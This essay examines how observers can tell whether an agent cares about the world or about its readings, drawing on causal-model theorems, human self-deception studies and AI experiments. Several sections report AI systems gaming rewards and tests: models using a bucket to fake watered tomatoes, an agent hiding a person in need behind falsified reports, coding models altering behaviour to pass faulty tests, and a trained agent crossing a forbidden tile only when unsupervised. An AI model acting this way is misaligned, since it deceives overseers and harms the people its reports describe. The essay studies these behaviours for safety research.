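An observer who knows an agent's goal can learn a lot about the agent's model from its behaviour. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent's responses to changes in its environment determine a causal model of that environment. The model covers everything that affects the agent's utility, including things the agent never observes.

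Their method is to vary a probability and find the point where the agent changes its choice. Suppose an experimenter sets the share of leaking tanks and tells it to a world-caring keeper who knows the true sensor map. After a "low" reading, the keeper starts making repairs when the share passes about 4.5%. After a "normal" reading, it starts at about 79%. At both points the keeper must believe the probability of a leak is 0.3, because repairing and waiting are equally good there. This gives two equations, and their only solution is a gauge that is right 9 times in 10 whether or not the tank leaks.

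The theorem has several conditions:

- The experimenter knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent chooses well under every *local intervention*, and under random mixtures of them. Such an intervention changes an item's value by a fixed rule or hides one of the agent's observations.
- The agent knows which intervention is in force.
- The best choice depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's decision doesn't influence anything in the environment that affects its utility.

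The last condition excludes both repairing the tank and jamming the gauge. It would allow a keeper to order replacement water for 3, and the world-caring keeper's calculation would be the same. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that change the environment, but they don't prove it. The result also has rare exceptions, in which an item affects the spread of the agent's payoffs but not their average, so changing it doesn't change the best choice. If the agent falls short of the best expected utility, the recovered model becomes less accurate and may omit weak causal links.

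A wrong assumption about an agent's goal can lead to a precise but false model of its beliefs. If the percept-caring keeper can repair the tank but can't jam the gauge, it starts repairing at 6.25% after "low" and about 84% after "normal". An experimenter who mistook it for a world-caring keeper would conclude that it believes the gauge gives false alarms for 14.5% of sound tanks and misses 6.8% of leaks. A world-caring keeper with those beliefs would change its choice at the same points, so these responses would not expose the error.

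*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions change their environment. It shows that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy reveals how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The paper compares its method, which uses an agent's policy and goal to work out a model of the world, with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses the policy and the model to work out the goal.

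To estimate how often an action leads to a particular result, the experimenter in effect asks the agent to bet. The agent is given a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, and its first move commits it to one of them. In both, it takes the action *n* times, but one requires the result at most *k* times and the other requires it more than *k* times. An agent that knows the true probability picks the easier target. As the experimenter raises *k*, the agent's choice switches near the number of results it expects, so dividing the value of *k* at the switch by *n* gives an estimate of the probability.

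The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided that the agent is more than half as likely as the best possible agent to achieve each goal in the set. In one example, the true probability is 0.35, *n* is 20, and the agent is always at least 80% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. Its choice then switches at *k* = 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate is between 0.25 and 0.35.

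The extended theorem holds even if every state produces the same reading, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive". Such an agent can't tell whether it has succeeded, but its goals concern the real states, so it must know the probabilities to choose its first move well. After that, it can move at random until it has taken the action often enough. This works because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay were penalised.

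He also points out that if the goals concerned observations instead of states, an agent could be optimal without knowing the world. He leaves open how much such an agent's choices would still reveal about the world. A percept-caring keeper who can jam the gauge without penalty is an extreme case. It gets 10 in every episode whatever it believes about the tank, so its choices reveal nothing about how often tanks leak.

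## What have experiments with people found?

The example tells us what the tank keepers want, but researchers have to infer people's goals from what they do. People may also want to believe that things are going well, which neither keeper does. Most of the research concerns this wish, so it only partly supports the percept-caring model. Someone who wants to believe that the tank is holding gains nothing from jamming the sensor if they remember doing it, whereas someone who wants a "normal" reading still gets one.

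### Faking a heart test

One experiment comes close to letting people jam a gauge. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984), 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after a minute on an exercise bicycle. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes the procedure. Between the first trial and the exercise, the experimenters told the students that an inborn heart condition shortens life, and that doctors can detect it from the way exercise changes a person's tolerance of cold. Some students heard that a bad heart raises tolerance, and others that it lowers it. Most students' tolerance then changed in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. Exercise alone can't explain this, because the favourable direction was different for the two groups.

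The heart is like a tank that nobody can repair, and the time in the water is the reading. A student who wanted a good reading for its own sake would fake the test. A student who wanted to believe their heart was healthy would also fake it, provided they could avoid noticing that they were doing so. But a student who cared only about having a healthy heart might fake it too, by mistaking evidence of a healthy heart for a way to get one.

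Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment makes this confusion plausible. They told each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide elections. One theory allowed students to imagine that their own decision to vote would induce like-minded people to vote too. Students given that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both theories. An election result is a state of the world, so these students seem to have cared about the world and misjudged what their action could do.

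The cold-water students' answers afterwards point more towards belief. According to a summary on the website Dinamicas Grupales, about 20% of the nine students who admitted changing their tolerance on purpose thought they had the healthier heart, compared with about 60% of those who denied it. This is a second-hand account of a very small group, and 20% of nine is not a whole number of people. The difference could also arise without self-deception, since a student whose tolerance really did change in the favourable direction could truthfully deny changing it on purpose and would have some reason to think their heart was healthy. Students may also have wanted to look healthy to the experimenters, whatever they believed themselves.

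Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the deniers deceived themselves the way one person deceives another. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, rejects that comparison. He argues that the wish for a healthy heart could have led students both to change their tolerance and to believe they weren't trying to, without any intention to deceive. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that biased interpretation of evidence isn't enough to explain the students' behaviour, because they manufactured the evidence, and to do that some part of the mind must distinguish the natural tolerance from the faked one.

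Their own model separates the process that chooses an action from the process that draws conclusions from it. If a person chooses *x*, such as a number of seconds in the water, their total utility is

*u*(*x*, θ) + λ Σ<sub>θ′</sub> *v*(θ′) · *p*(θ′ | *x*).

θ is the person's true but hidden characteristic, *u* is the ordinary pleasure or pain of *x*, and *v*(θ′) is how good it would feel to discover that the characteristic was θ′. The probability *p*(θ′ | *x*) is what the person infers from their own choice, and λ is the weight they give to this second kind of utility. A person who understands why they chose *x* should learn little about themselves from the choice. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec expect people with this awareness to find their own statements about themselves less convincing, but not necessarily to stop making them. The percept-caring keeper is more like someone who keeps making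 a claim they don't believe than like someone who is persuaded by their own claim.

In one experiment, people repeatedly judged their own performance in a categorisation contest. These judgements couldn't improve their performance, but larger financial incentives changed how far people deceived themselves. Confidence was highest among people who deceived themselves moderately. Those who deceived themselves most gained less confidence, as we would expect if people begin to discount evidence they fake too often.

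Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, used a dot-tracking task in four experiments to test a related idea, that people can fool themselves only when the situation is vague enough for them to treat a deliberate action as something they merely observed. This condition helps to separate the motives, because a person who wanted only the favourable reading would not need vagueness.

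### Investors who look less after bad news

People can also protect a belief by not looking at the evidence. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, compared how often investors checked their accounts online with recent movements in the stock market. They used data from a Swedish state pension scheme from 2002 to 2004, with an average of 10,903 log-ins a day, and from the American investment company Vanguard from 2006 to mid-2008, with about 417,000 a day.

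They compared each day's market index with its average over the previous four days. In Sweden, a rise of one percentage point in this measure was associated with 120 to 140 more account checks, just over 1% of the daily average. At Vanguard, the same rise was associated with 18,000 to 23,000 more log-ins, or about 4% to 6%. The Vanguard result was statistically strong in both versions of the analysis, but one of the two Swedish versions gave only weak evidence.

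In their explanation, definite knowledge affects people more than suspicion does. The investor judges gains and losses against a reference level of wealth. Let *p* be the gain or loss that the investor already expects from the news, α the extra emotional impact of checking, and θ the share of the old reference level that remains if the investor doesn't check. If we ignore attitudes to risk, the benefit of checking is (α − θ)*p*. Suppose the investor expects a loss of 10, with α = 0.5 and θ = 0.2. Checking feels like a loss of 15 now and nothing later, while not checking feels like a loss of 10 now and 2 later, so the investor is better off by 3 if they don't check. If they expect a gain of 10 instead, they are better off by 3 if they check.

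Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to showing concern for the reading itself. The investor already knows that the market has fallen, and the account balance is as likely to be a pleasant surprise as an unpleasant one, yet seeing the balance still matters to the investor. But nobody in the study could falsify the balance, and in the model the investor always learns the truth in the end and interprets it correctly.

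An investor who cared only about money might also check less after a fall, perhaps because investors check when they want to trade, and they trade more when prices rise. Karlsson and colleagues tested this with the Swedish data, which recorded trades. Account checks still had a correlation of 0.35 with the market index after allowing for trades, while trades had a correlation of only 0.04 with the index after allowing for checks. The Vanguard data didn't record individual trades, so the researchers used total market trading volume instead. They also considered whether the media cover rising markets more, but knew of no evidence for this. Some investors may also expect to panic and sell at a low price if they look, and so stay away to protect their savings, as the panicking keeper covers the gauge to protect the payoff.

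The 2009 study used daily totals, which can't show how individuals differ. *The Ostrich Effect*, by Loewenstein, Seppi and colleagues, later followed individual accounts over two years and sorted investors into "ostriches" and "anti-ostriches". On average, investors still checked more after gains, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Seppi works. Investors also checked less when the market expected high volatility, and the ostrich pattern was more common among men, older people and those with larger balances. The finding about balances fits poorly with the view that people look away only when the information has little value, because people with large balances usually have more to gain from a good decision.

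The pattern also appears with ordinary bank accounts. In the World Economic Forum's *What is the 'ostrich effect'* (2018), researchers describe matching log-ins with records of income, spending, balances and credit limits. They conclude that people avoid bad news, and that the direct drawbacks and benefits of information don't explain when people look.

### Declining a test for Huntington's disease

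Huntington's disease gradually damages movement and thought, usually from middle age, and has no cure. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene expansion that causes it. A blood test shows with certainty whether they have inherited it, and the result can affect major decisions. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test when they enrolled. Only about 7% took it over ten years.

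The untested people were too optimistic. As the risk implied by their symptoms rose towards 100%, their average estimate of their own risk rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Among those whose examiners were at least 99% sure they had the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance they carried the gene expansion.

The test could have changed some decisions, because people who knew they carried the expansion differed from people who knew they didn't on five of eight life choices, including retirement, pregnancy and divorce. Untested people generally behaved like those who knew they didn't carry it. For four of the five choices, this was true even of people whose symptoms put their risk above 90%, though that group showed some sign of a change in retirement. Untested people's actions therefore matched their optimistic answers.

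Price doesn't explain the refusals well either. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, and the required consultations perhaps doubled it, but only 20% of people called financial cost an important reason for not testing, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. Some people may have feared that an insurer would learn the result, which could deter even someone who cared only about outcomes. But testing before symptoms was only slightly more common in Canada (about 7%), where public health care reduces that worry, than in the United States (about 5%).

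A further finding suggests that people were avoiding the belief rather than the reading. In a separate group, 75% of people who had noticed symptoms without having taken the test went on to take it as confirmation. Someone who simply hated to see a positive result would still have had a reason to refuse, whereas someone who already believed the worst had no hopeful belief left to protect. However, the result could also be used as proof in a disability claim, which might have been valuable enough to outweigh a dislike of seeing it.

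### Utility that depends on beliefs

Economists can explain such refusals by letting utility depend on what people believe while they wait as well as on what eventually happens. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2001) included feelings about the future in utility. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005) developed a model of *optimal expectations*, in which people hold the beliefs that serve them best overall, even if those beliefs are inaccurate. In Oster and colleagues' version, an untested person has the utility

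*U* = δ · *E*[*u* | π] + *E*[*u* | *p*],

where *p* is the true probability of disease, π is the probability that the person believes, and δ is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of anticipation. The first term is the pleasure of looking forward, and the second is what the person can really expect. The person must also act on π, so a false belief can lead to the wrong plans. They need not choose the belief consciously, and might arrive at it by ignoring unwelcome signs.

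Suppose good health is worth 10 and illness 0, the wrong plans lose 3 in either case, *p* is 0.5, and δ is 0.4. Without a test, the person does best to believe they are certainly healthy and plan accordingly. A test removes their freedom to choose what to believe but lets them make the right plans.

| | Anticipation | Expected outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5 | 7.5 |
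| Free test | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 7 |

The person declines the free test, and would need a payment of at least 0.5 to take it. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the test takes away something the person values. As long as an untested person would plan for good health, the test is worth *p* × (3 − 10δ). If δ is below 0.3, the test is worth taking, and its value rises with the risk. This fits the data, as Oster and colleagues also found that people with clearer symptoms were more likely to take the test.

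A person whose beliefs are always accurate can also refuse the test, but only if anticipation is not proportional to the probability of good health. If anticipation is worth 10δ times the square root of that probability, for example, a 50% chance of good health gives 7.07δ without the test and an average of 5δ with it. The test improves the expected outcome by 1.5, so this person refuses it if δ is above about 0.72. Oster and colleagues reject a model of this general kind for their data because it can't explain why people's stated beliefs were wrong.

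Oster and colleagues also consider whether people simply procrastinate, but a simple version of that explanation doesn't predict false beliefs either. A model of wishful thinking, in which desires directly distort beliefs, fits the data nearly as well as their own model. The title of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* suggests a medical explanation, that the disease itself makes people less aware of their symptoms. In reply to a similar worry, Oster and colleagues argue that confusion wouldn't consistently lower people's estimates, and that the bias also appears in people with mild signs. But being unaware of symptoms would lower the estimates. They made some allowance for unnoticed symptoms when they calculated the true risk, but this may not be enough to rule out the medical explanation.

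If the optimal expectations model is right, a less accurate test might attract more people, because it would leave them some hope. An agent that cared only about the state of the world could never gain from making the test less accurate.

### Good and bad news about oneself

People can look at a reading and still give it the wrong weight. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people objective information about their own intelligence and beauty. After good news, people's conclusions were close to what probability theory prescribes. After bad news, they paid too little attention to the strength of the evidence, their conclusions were much less predictable, and they were averse to learning more. In a neutral control task, people responded to good and bad news in the same way.

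Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely to be in the top or bottom half of a group, and gets a report that is right three times in four. Under the theory, a good report should raise their probability of being in the top half to 75%, and a bad one should lower it to 25%. Someone who moves to 75% after good news but only to 40% after bad news is protecting a belief rather than the reading, because they haven't changed the report and can still see its result.

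Comparing reactions in this way gives stronger evidence than the finding that most people rate themselves above average. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec note that rational inference can sometimes produce that result. Suppose half of all drivers are bad, one in five bad drivers has had an accident, and no good driver has. Then 90% of drivers have had no accident, and each of them can correctly conclude that they have about a 56% chance of being a good driver.

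People don't seem to distort every belief that would be pleasant to hold. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments with more than 1,500 participants and 5,600 observations, on subjects such as cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness. The news could make participants feel better or worse about the world, but it didn't affect their self-image or serve any other purpose for them. On average, they trusted good news no more than bad, and the estimate was precise. An experiment that used an impersonal gauge might therefore find no distortion, even in people who would fake a test of their own heart.

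## What have experiments with artificial agents found?

Experimenters can set an artificial agent's reward, record the true state of its world alongside every reading, and repeat an episode hundreds of times. Nobody could do this in the studies of heart tests and bank accounts. But experimenters still have to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour, because the reward they choose doesn't determine what goal the trained agent will have.

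### Tomatoes and blocks

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small garden in which an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. On every step, each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent steps on the square that holds a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head, and every tomato then looks watered to it. A second score, which the agent never sees, counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

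Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms in this garden and several other small worlds. Where the reward and the hidden score differed, the agents learned to collect reward but did badly by the hidden score. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm could find out what its designers intended. They also ask how an agent could know that the bucket is not an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. An agent that mistook the bucket for a sprinkler would resemble the keeper who mistakes the needle for the water, so time spent under the bucket doesn't prove that the agent prefers appearances.

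In the garden, the designers had put the means of tampering on its own square. *REALab* (2020) presents a simulated world where tampering follows from ordinary physics. The world stores the agent's feedback in physical objects, as *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) explains. For example, the distance between two blocks might represent a reward, so an agent can change its feedback, even by accident, by bumping into the blocks. *REALab* acknowledges that tampering is less likely in the simulation than in real life, because the blocks have less to do with the agent's task than people would. An agent that leaves the blocks alone might still tamper in other settings.

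In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models, AI systems trained on text, in the 2017 worlds by drawing each grid with characters. They told the models which character they controlled and which moves they could make, but not what the task was. The table shows average scores in the tomato garden over 100 episodes. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the highest possible scores are about 55 for tomatoes that look watered and 15 for tomatoes that are actually watered.

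| Model | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Three of the four models had two different scores, which can happen only if a model goes under the bucket while some tomatoes are dry. None of the three came close to the score it could have had by staying there. The fourth model's two scores were identical, so it probably never used the bucket. But it watered only a third of what was possible, so it may not have discovered what the bucket did.

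Nobody had told the models what the task was, so Çağatan and Zhao checked whether ignorance explained such failures. They used another of the 2017 worlds, a boat race where an agent can earn reward by going back and forth over one marker instead of completing laps. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. This resembles the test of explaining the gauge to the keeper and suggests much of the original failure was a misunderstanding. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without any explanation, so the rest of the Instruct model's shortfall may reflect a lack of skill.

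Misunderstanding can also make a model look good. In a third environment, the designers wanted the agent not to avoid a tile that could shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the hidden score because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

### An agent that can hide a person in need

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, preprint, November 2026) compares an agent that relies on reports with one that relies on the state the reports describe. In the simulated world, a few people sometimes become thirsty, and the agent must bring them water within two steps. The agent can also spend a step on its own task to earn a reward. A faster version of that task earns slightly more but leaves no time to help anyone who is waiting.

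The agent gives each action an acceptability score between 0 and 1, rather than weighing people's needs against its own reward. If any actions score at least 0.5, it may choose only among those, and it takes the one that brings it the most reward. An action that leaves a request unmet should score 0.2, and giving someone poisoned water should score 0. The experiment tests what happens to these scores when the agent can falsify the evidence behind them.

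After training, Balogh gave the agent a new action called "hide". It paid as much as the fast task and did nothing for anyone who was waiting. It also had one of two further effects:

- In the first variant, a witness always reported that everything was fine after the agent hid, although the agent could still see the person correctly.
- In the second, the person disappeared from the agent's view one step before the deadline, so nobody observed that the request went unmet.

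In the terms used for the tank, the first variant falsifies a separate channel that only keeps score, while the second falsifies one that the agent also uses to see what is happening.

One agent learned its acceptability scores from the reports. It gave hiding the full score of 1.00 and hid on almost every step. Someone was waiting about half the time. Its real rate of harm was 0.264 per step, 22 times the unavoidable rate of about 0.012, but the reported rate was zero. In the second variant, requests that went unmet while no one was observing accounted for 0.240 of the real harm.

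The other agent based its scores on changes in the person's state. The first time it saw that hiding would leave a request unmet, it gave hiding a score of 0.20 in that situation. It never hid when doing so would cause harm, and its rate of harm stayed at the unavoidable minimum. It could still hide when nobody needed anything. The results were the same when hiding was available from the start of training, although Balogh had expected the order of events to matter.

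The second agent was not fooled when the person vanished from view because Balogh had built in a rule that a request counts as unmet if it disappears without the person receiving water. In effect, this gave the agent a correct bridge hypothesis for this kind of tampering. Balogh accepts that the rule would not help if the agent could fake the delivery of water. The experiment therefore shows that a goal about the state can withstand false reports if the agent knows how to interpret what it sees, but not that an agent would learn this interpretation unaided.

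The two agents also differed in method as well as in their source of evidence. The one that relied on the person's state calculated its scores from a table and a supplied model of the ordinary actions, while the other learned them from labels. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same method and change only the evidence. In a separate test without the hiding action, an agent that learned from labels caused no avoidable harm in four runs but 0.199 per step in the fifth, so this method can fail even when no report is false.

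The first agent hid because hiding earned a high reward and the false report removed the objection, not because it wanted a good report for its own sake. It behaved like a keeper who wants to avoid paying for a repair and so has to show an inspector a "normal" reading. The figures come from five runs in a very small world, reported in a single-author preprint, so other researchers still need to repeat the work in more complex settings.

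### What readings are worth to trained robots

Balogh's agents could falsify evidence but did not have to give up anything to get it. In *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025) withheld readings from simulated robots to find out how much accurate evidence is worth to a trained agent. The robots' seven tasks included catching a ball in a cup, fitting a nut over a peg and threading a needle. Each robot planned several moves whenever it observed its surroundings, so the researchers could make it carry out part of its plan without observing again. They measured the reward it lost as a fraction of what it earned when it observed at every step.

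In most of the tasks, the robots did just as well when they observed only one step in five. In three tabletop tasks, including the nut and the needle, their performance did not fall much even when they observed only once, at the start. In other tasks, such as catching the ball or pushing a T-shaped block into place, performance fell more and more steeply as observations became rarer.

These results fit Good's theorem, because the simulations were fully predictable. A perfect planner that knew the starting position could work out everything that followed, so no later reading would change its plan. The researchers checked this in a simple grid of four rooms. An ideal planner gained nothing from further readings when the robot's moves always worked as intended, but readings became valuable when some moves went astray at random. Their value increased as this happened more often. Errors in the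 planner's model of the world had a similar effect.

Skill also made the robots less dependent on their sensors. In two of the tasks, Krishna and colleagues compared the same robot at different stages of training, and the fully trained version's performance fell less when it observed less often. Performance also fell less in robots with larger networks. A robot that had learned its task well enough to predict what its sensors would show could ignore them, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it did not care about the world.

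We can't tell from the experiment which kind of goal the robots had. Their sensors showed the complete state without error, so a goal about readings and a goal about the state would have led to the same behaviour, as with the two tank keepers who had a perfect gauge. The robots also never chose whether to observe, so the losses measure how useful the readings were for the task, not what a robot would have given up to get them. To distinguish the two goals, an experimenter could add errors to the sensor after the robot's last useful decision and let the robot give something up to remove them.

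### Programs that pass the wrong test

Software developers check a program by running tests, which compare its output with the expected answer. A test is therefore a kind of sensor, and the state it should report is whether the program meets its specification. When language models write programs, researchers can make the reading conflict with the state by putting a mistake in the test.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests for tasks from two existing collections, one of 349 repairs to large software projects and the other of 103 self-contained programming problems. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected answer so that it contradicted the specification. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. A model could therefore pass only by departing from the specification. They told the models to follow the specification,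 to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to alter the tests.

This resembles the test with a display that only keeps score, except that the display always reads "low" for a sound tank. A model that cares about the specification should write a correct program and accept that it will fail the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on the repairs with one wrong answer, but only 2.9% of the time on the self-contained problems with one wrong answer. On the repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

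These passes don't all show a preference for the reading, because developers often use tests to express what they want, and a model might reasonably treat the test as right and the specification as out of date. Zhong and colleagues tried several instructions on the self-contained problems with contradictory tests. Without instructions about faulty tests, GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the time, whether or not they were told to pass the tests. With the strictest instructions, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

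Giving strict instructions, like explaining the gauge, shows whether an agent changes its behaviour once it understands what the reading is for. GPT-5's response is consistent with correcting a mistake. But a model could also infer from the strict instructions that somebody expects faulty tests, so one that feared being caught might respond in the same way. The strict instructions had less effect on the large repairs, where using them instead of a looser version lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

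The researchers also let the models end a task by reporting that it needed human attention. On the repairs with contradictory tests, this lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A model that wanted only to pass the tests would have had no reason to report the problem, because doing so gave up its chance of passing. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-5 and o3 didn't want only to pass, though it doesn't show that they cared about the specification. They may have wanted some acceptable way to finish.

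Hiding the tests reduced the rate to almost zero. This result is less informative than the one from the similar experiment with a cover over the gauge, because a model can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. The rate would have fallen whatever the model's goal was. To learn about that goal, the researchers would need to look for a change in some other behaviour, such as how carefully the model followed the specification.

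*SpecBench* (2026) gives agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests that are correct but incomplete, and compares their results on those tests with their results on hidden ones. The hidden tests are like an inspection of the tank that the keeper can't influence. If an agent does well on the visible tests and badly on the hidden ones, its program has produced a favourable reading without fully meeting the specification. An honest programmer who had misunderstood part of the task could produce the same gap, so the gap alone does not identify a goal. *SpecBench* also points out that a small gap doesn't prove that the program is correct, because the hidden tests are limited too.

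Differences in opportunity make models harder to compare. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes of four types in 21 games and records whether models use them. A model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, even when the loopholes were of the same type, partly because some were easier to find. A model that leaves a loophole alone may not have noticed it, just as a keeper may leave a gauge alone because jamming it takes too much effort.

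*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looks at five collections of tasks that developers use to compare AI agents. It counts confirmed violations separately from unearned passes that a model may not have sought deliberately. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the rate of confirmed violations rose from one generation of models to the next, though not at every step. The rates also depend on the loopholes in each task, so the paper does not treat them as a property of the models. More capable models may care more about scores, or they may be better at finding ways to raise them.

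METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which had attacked another company during an evaluation seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. Such an interest in the scoring system is no clearer as evidence of the agents' goals, because both tank keepers would also study an unfamiliar gauge.

### Do rewards produce agents that want reward?

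Researchers disagree about which kind of agent these experiments probably produced. On one view, an agent trained by reward comes to have reward as its goal and will tamper with the source of that reward if it can. Leike and colleagues, citing Ring and Orseau, write that any agent trained this way will be vulnerable to a delusion box. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model in their experiment treats passing the tests as the way to maximise its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne similarly argue that an advanced agent would probably intervene in its reward.

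Steven Byrnes defends the other view in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. The agent can't use its reward function to evaluate imagined events, so it must learn from experience what to want. When an outcome brings more reward than the agent expected, the learning process makes whatever the agent was thinking about more desirable to it. Although reward drives this process, the agent wants things in its own model of the world, such as food or friendship.

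The reward signal may itself be one of these things. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, which competes with other desires, from a strong one, which leaves no room for anything else. He thinks that almost all people have the weak drive, if any. Three considerations affect how strong it becomes:

- The demon may give most of the credit to events just before an unexpected reward, which would favour causes of the reward over the signal itself.
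- Once the agent can predict a reward, nothing is left for the demon to correct. A child who has learned to want sweets doesn't start to want certain brain signals on learning that sweets cause them.
- Learning may favour simple patterns in what the agent senses over abstract ideas about the world, which would make a desire for readings more likely.

The tank example shows how the second consideration would work. Suppose the gauge is perfect, and the reward is 10 whenever the tank holds and the gauge reads "normal". The keeper gives each of these two things a number for how much it wants it, and predicts reward by adding the numbers for whichever are present. When the prediction is wrong, it changes the numbers it added by equal amounts. If it learns about the tank before it notices the gauge, its number for a sound tank rises to 10, which leaves no error, so its number for "normal" stays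 at zero. If it notices both from the start, each number rises to 5. Now suppose the tank leaks, and that a repair subtracts 3 from the reward while jamming the gauge subtracts nothing. This second keeper expects 5 from jamming the gauge and 7 from the repair. It has a weak desire for the reading but still repairs the tank, and would jam the gauge only if a repair subtracted more than 5.

Experience may remove this protection. If the reward follows the gauge, a keeper that once jams it over a leaking tank will get 10. A keeper that first learned about the tank expected no reward, so its desire for the reading will grow. If it goes on jamming the gauge over leaking tanks, its number for "normal" will approach 10 and its number for a sound tank will approach zero. Byrnes's keeper has no reason to try jamming, whereas the keeper in Cohen and colleagues' argument would try it to find out what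 the reward depends on. Which view is right may therefore depend on how much an agent explores during training and whether it happens to find a way to falsify its reward.

Byrnes doesn't claim that an agent with these desires would be safe. He writes that a robot controlled by a reward button might or might not want to take the button from its owner. His account also concerns agents explicitly designed with a separate world model and value function. He says an agent without this design may or may not plan ahead, and if it does, it may or may not aim at reward.

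Some evidence suggests that training by reward makes models more likely to exploit flaws in how they are scored. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a test that found exploitation rates of 0.6% for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further training by reward. The comparison involves only one family of models, and the survey calls it suggestive. The result also fits both views, since training might have given R1-Zero a general desire for high scores or reinforced particular habits that produced high scores during training.

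Çağatan and Zhao looked more closely at what such training changes. In one of their worlds, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half the episodes. Stepping on the tile loses the agent 30 points of reward only when the supervisor is there, but the hidden score drops by 30 every time. Before any training in this world, GPT-5-mini and the three other models from the tomato garden took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. An agent that was seeking reward and understood the rules would have avoided the tile when supervised, so these models probably hadn't understood the rules.

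The researchers then trained smaller models by reward. The largest reached about 40 points on the score it could see and 25 on the hidden score. Under the original rules, reaching the goal earns 50 points minus one for each step, so a model that always took the shortcut would average less than 35. The largest model must therefore have avoided the tile in most supervised episodes. The 15-point difference between its scores is what we would expect if it used the tile whenever the supervisor was absent. The researchers stopped this training run before it had fully settled.

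An agent that wants reward would behave this way, but so could an agent of the kind Byrnes describes, if it had learned to dislike the tile only when a supervisor was present. The shortcut did no damage in the simulated world, and the model could not have learned from the reward that its designers objected to the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to the models' "strong prior toward reward-maximizing behavior", but their account of the boat race suggests something less deliberate. The models found early on that going back and forth over a marker earned points, training reinforced this, and they never tried a full lap. The two larger models ended with about 22 points on the visible score and almost none on the hidden one. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which the researchers had not trained in this world, earned about 24 visible points by completing laps,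 and Leike and colleagues state that both ways of racing earn the same reward. Even a model that understood the race and wanted reward would therefore have had little reason to complete laps, so the trained models' behaviour can't show whether they wanted reward or had only picked up a habit.
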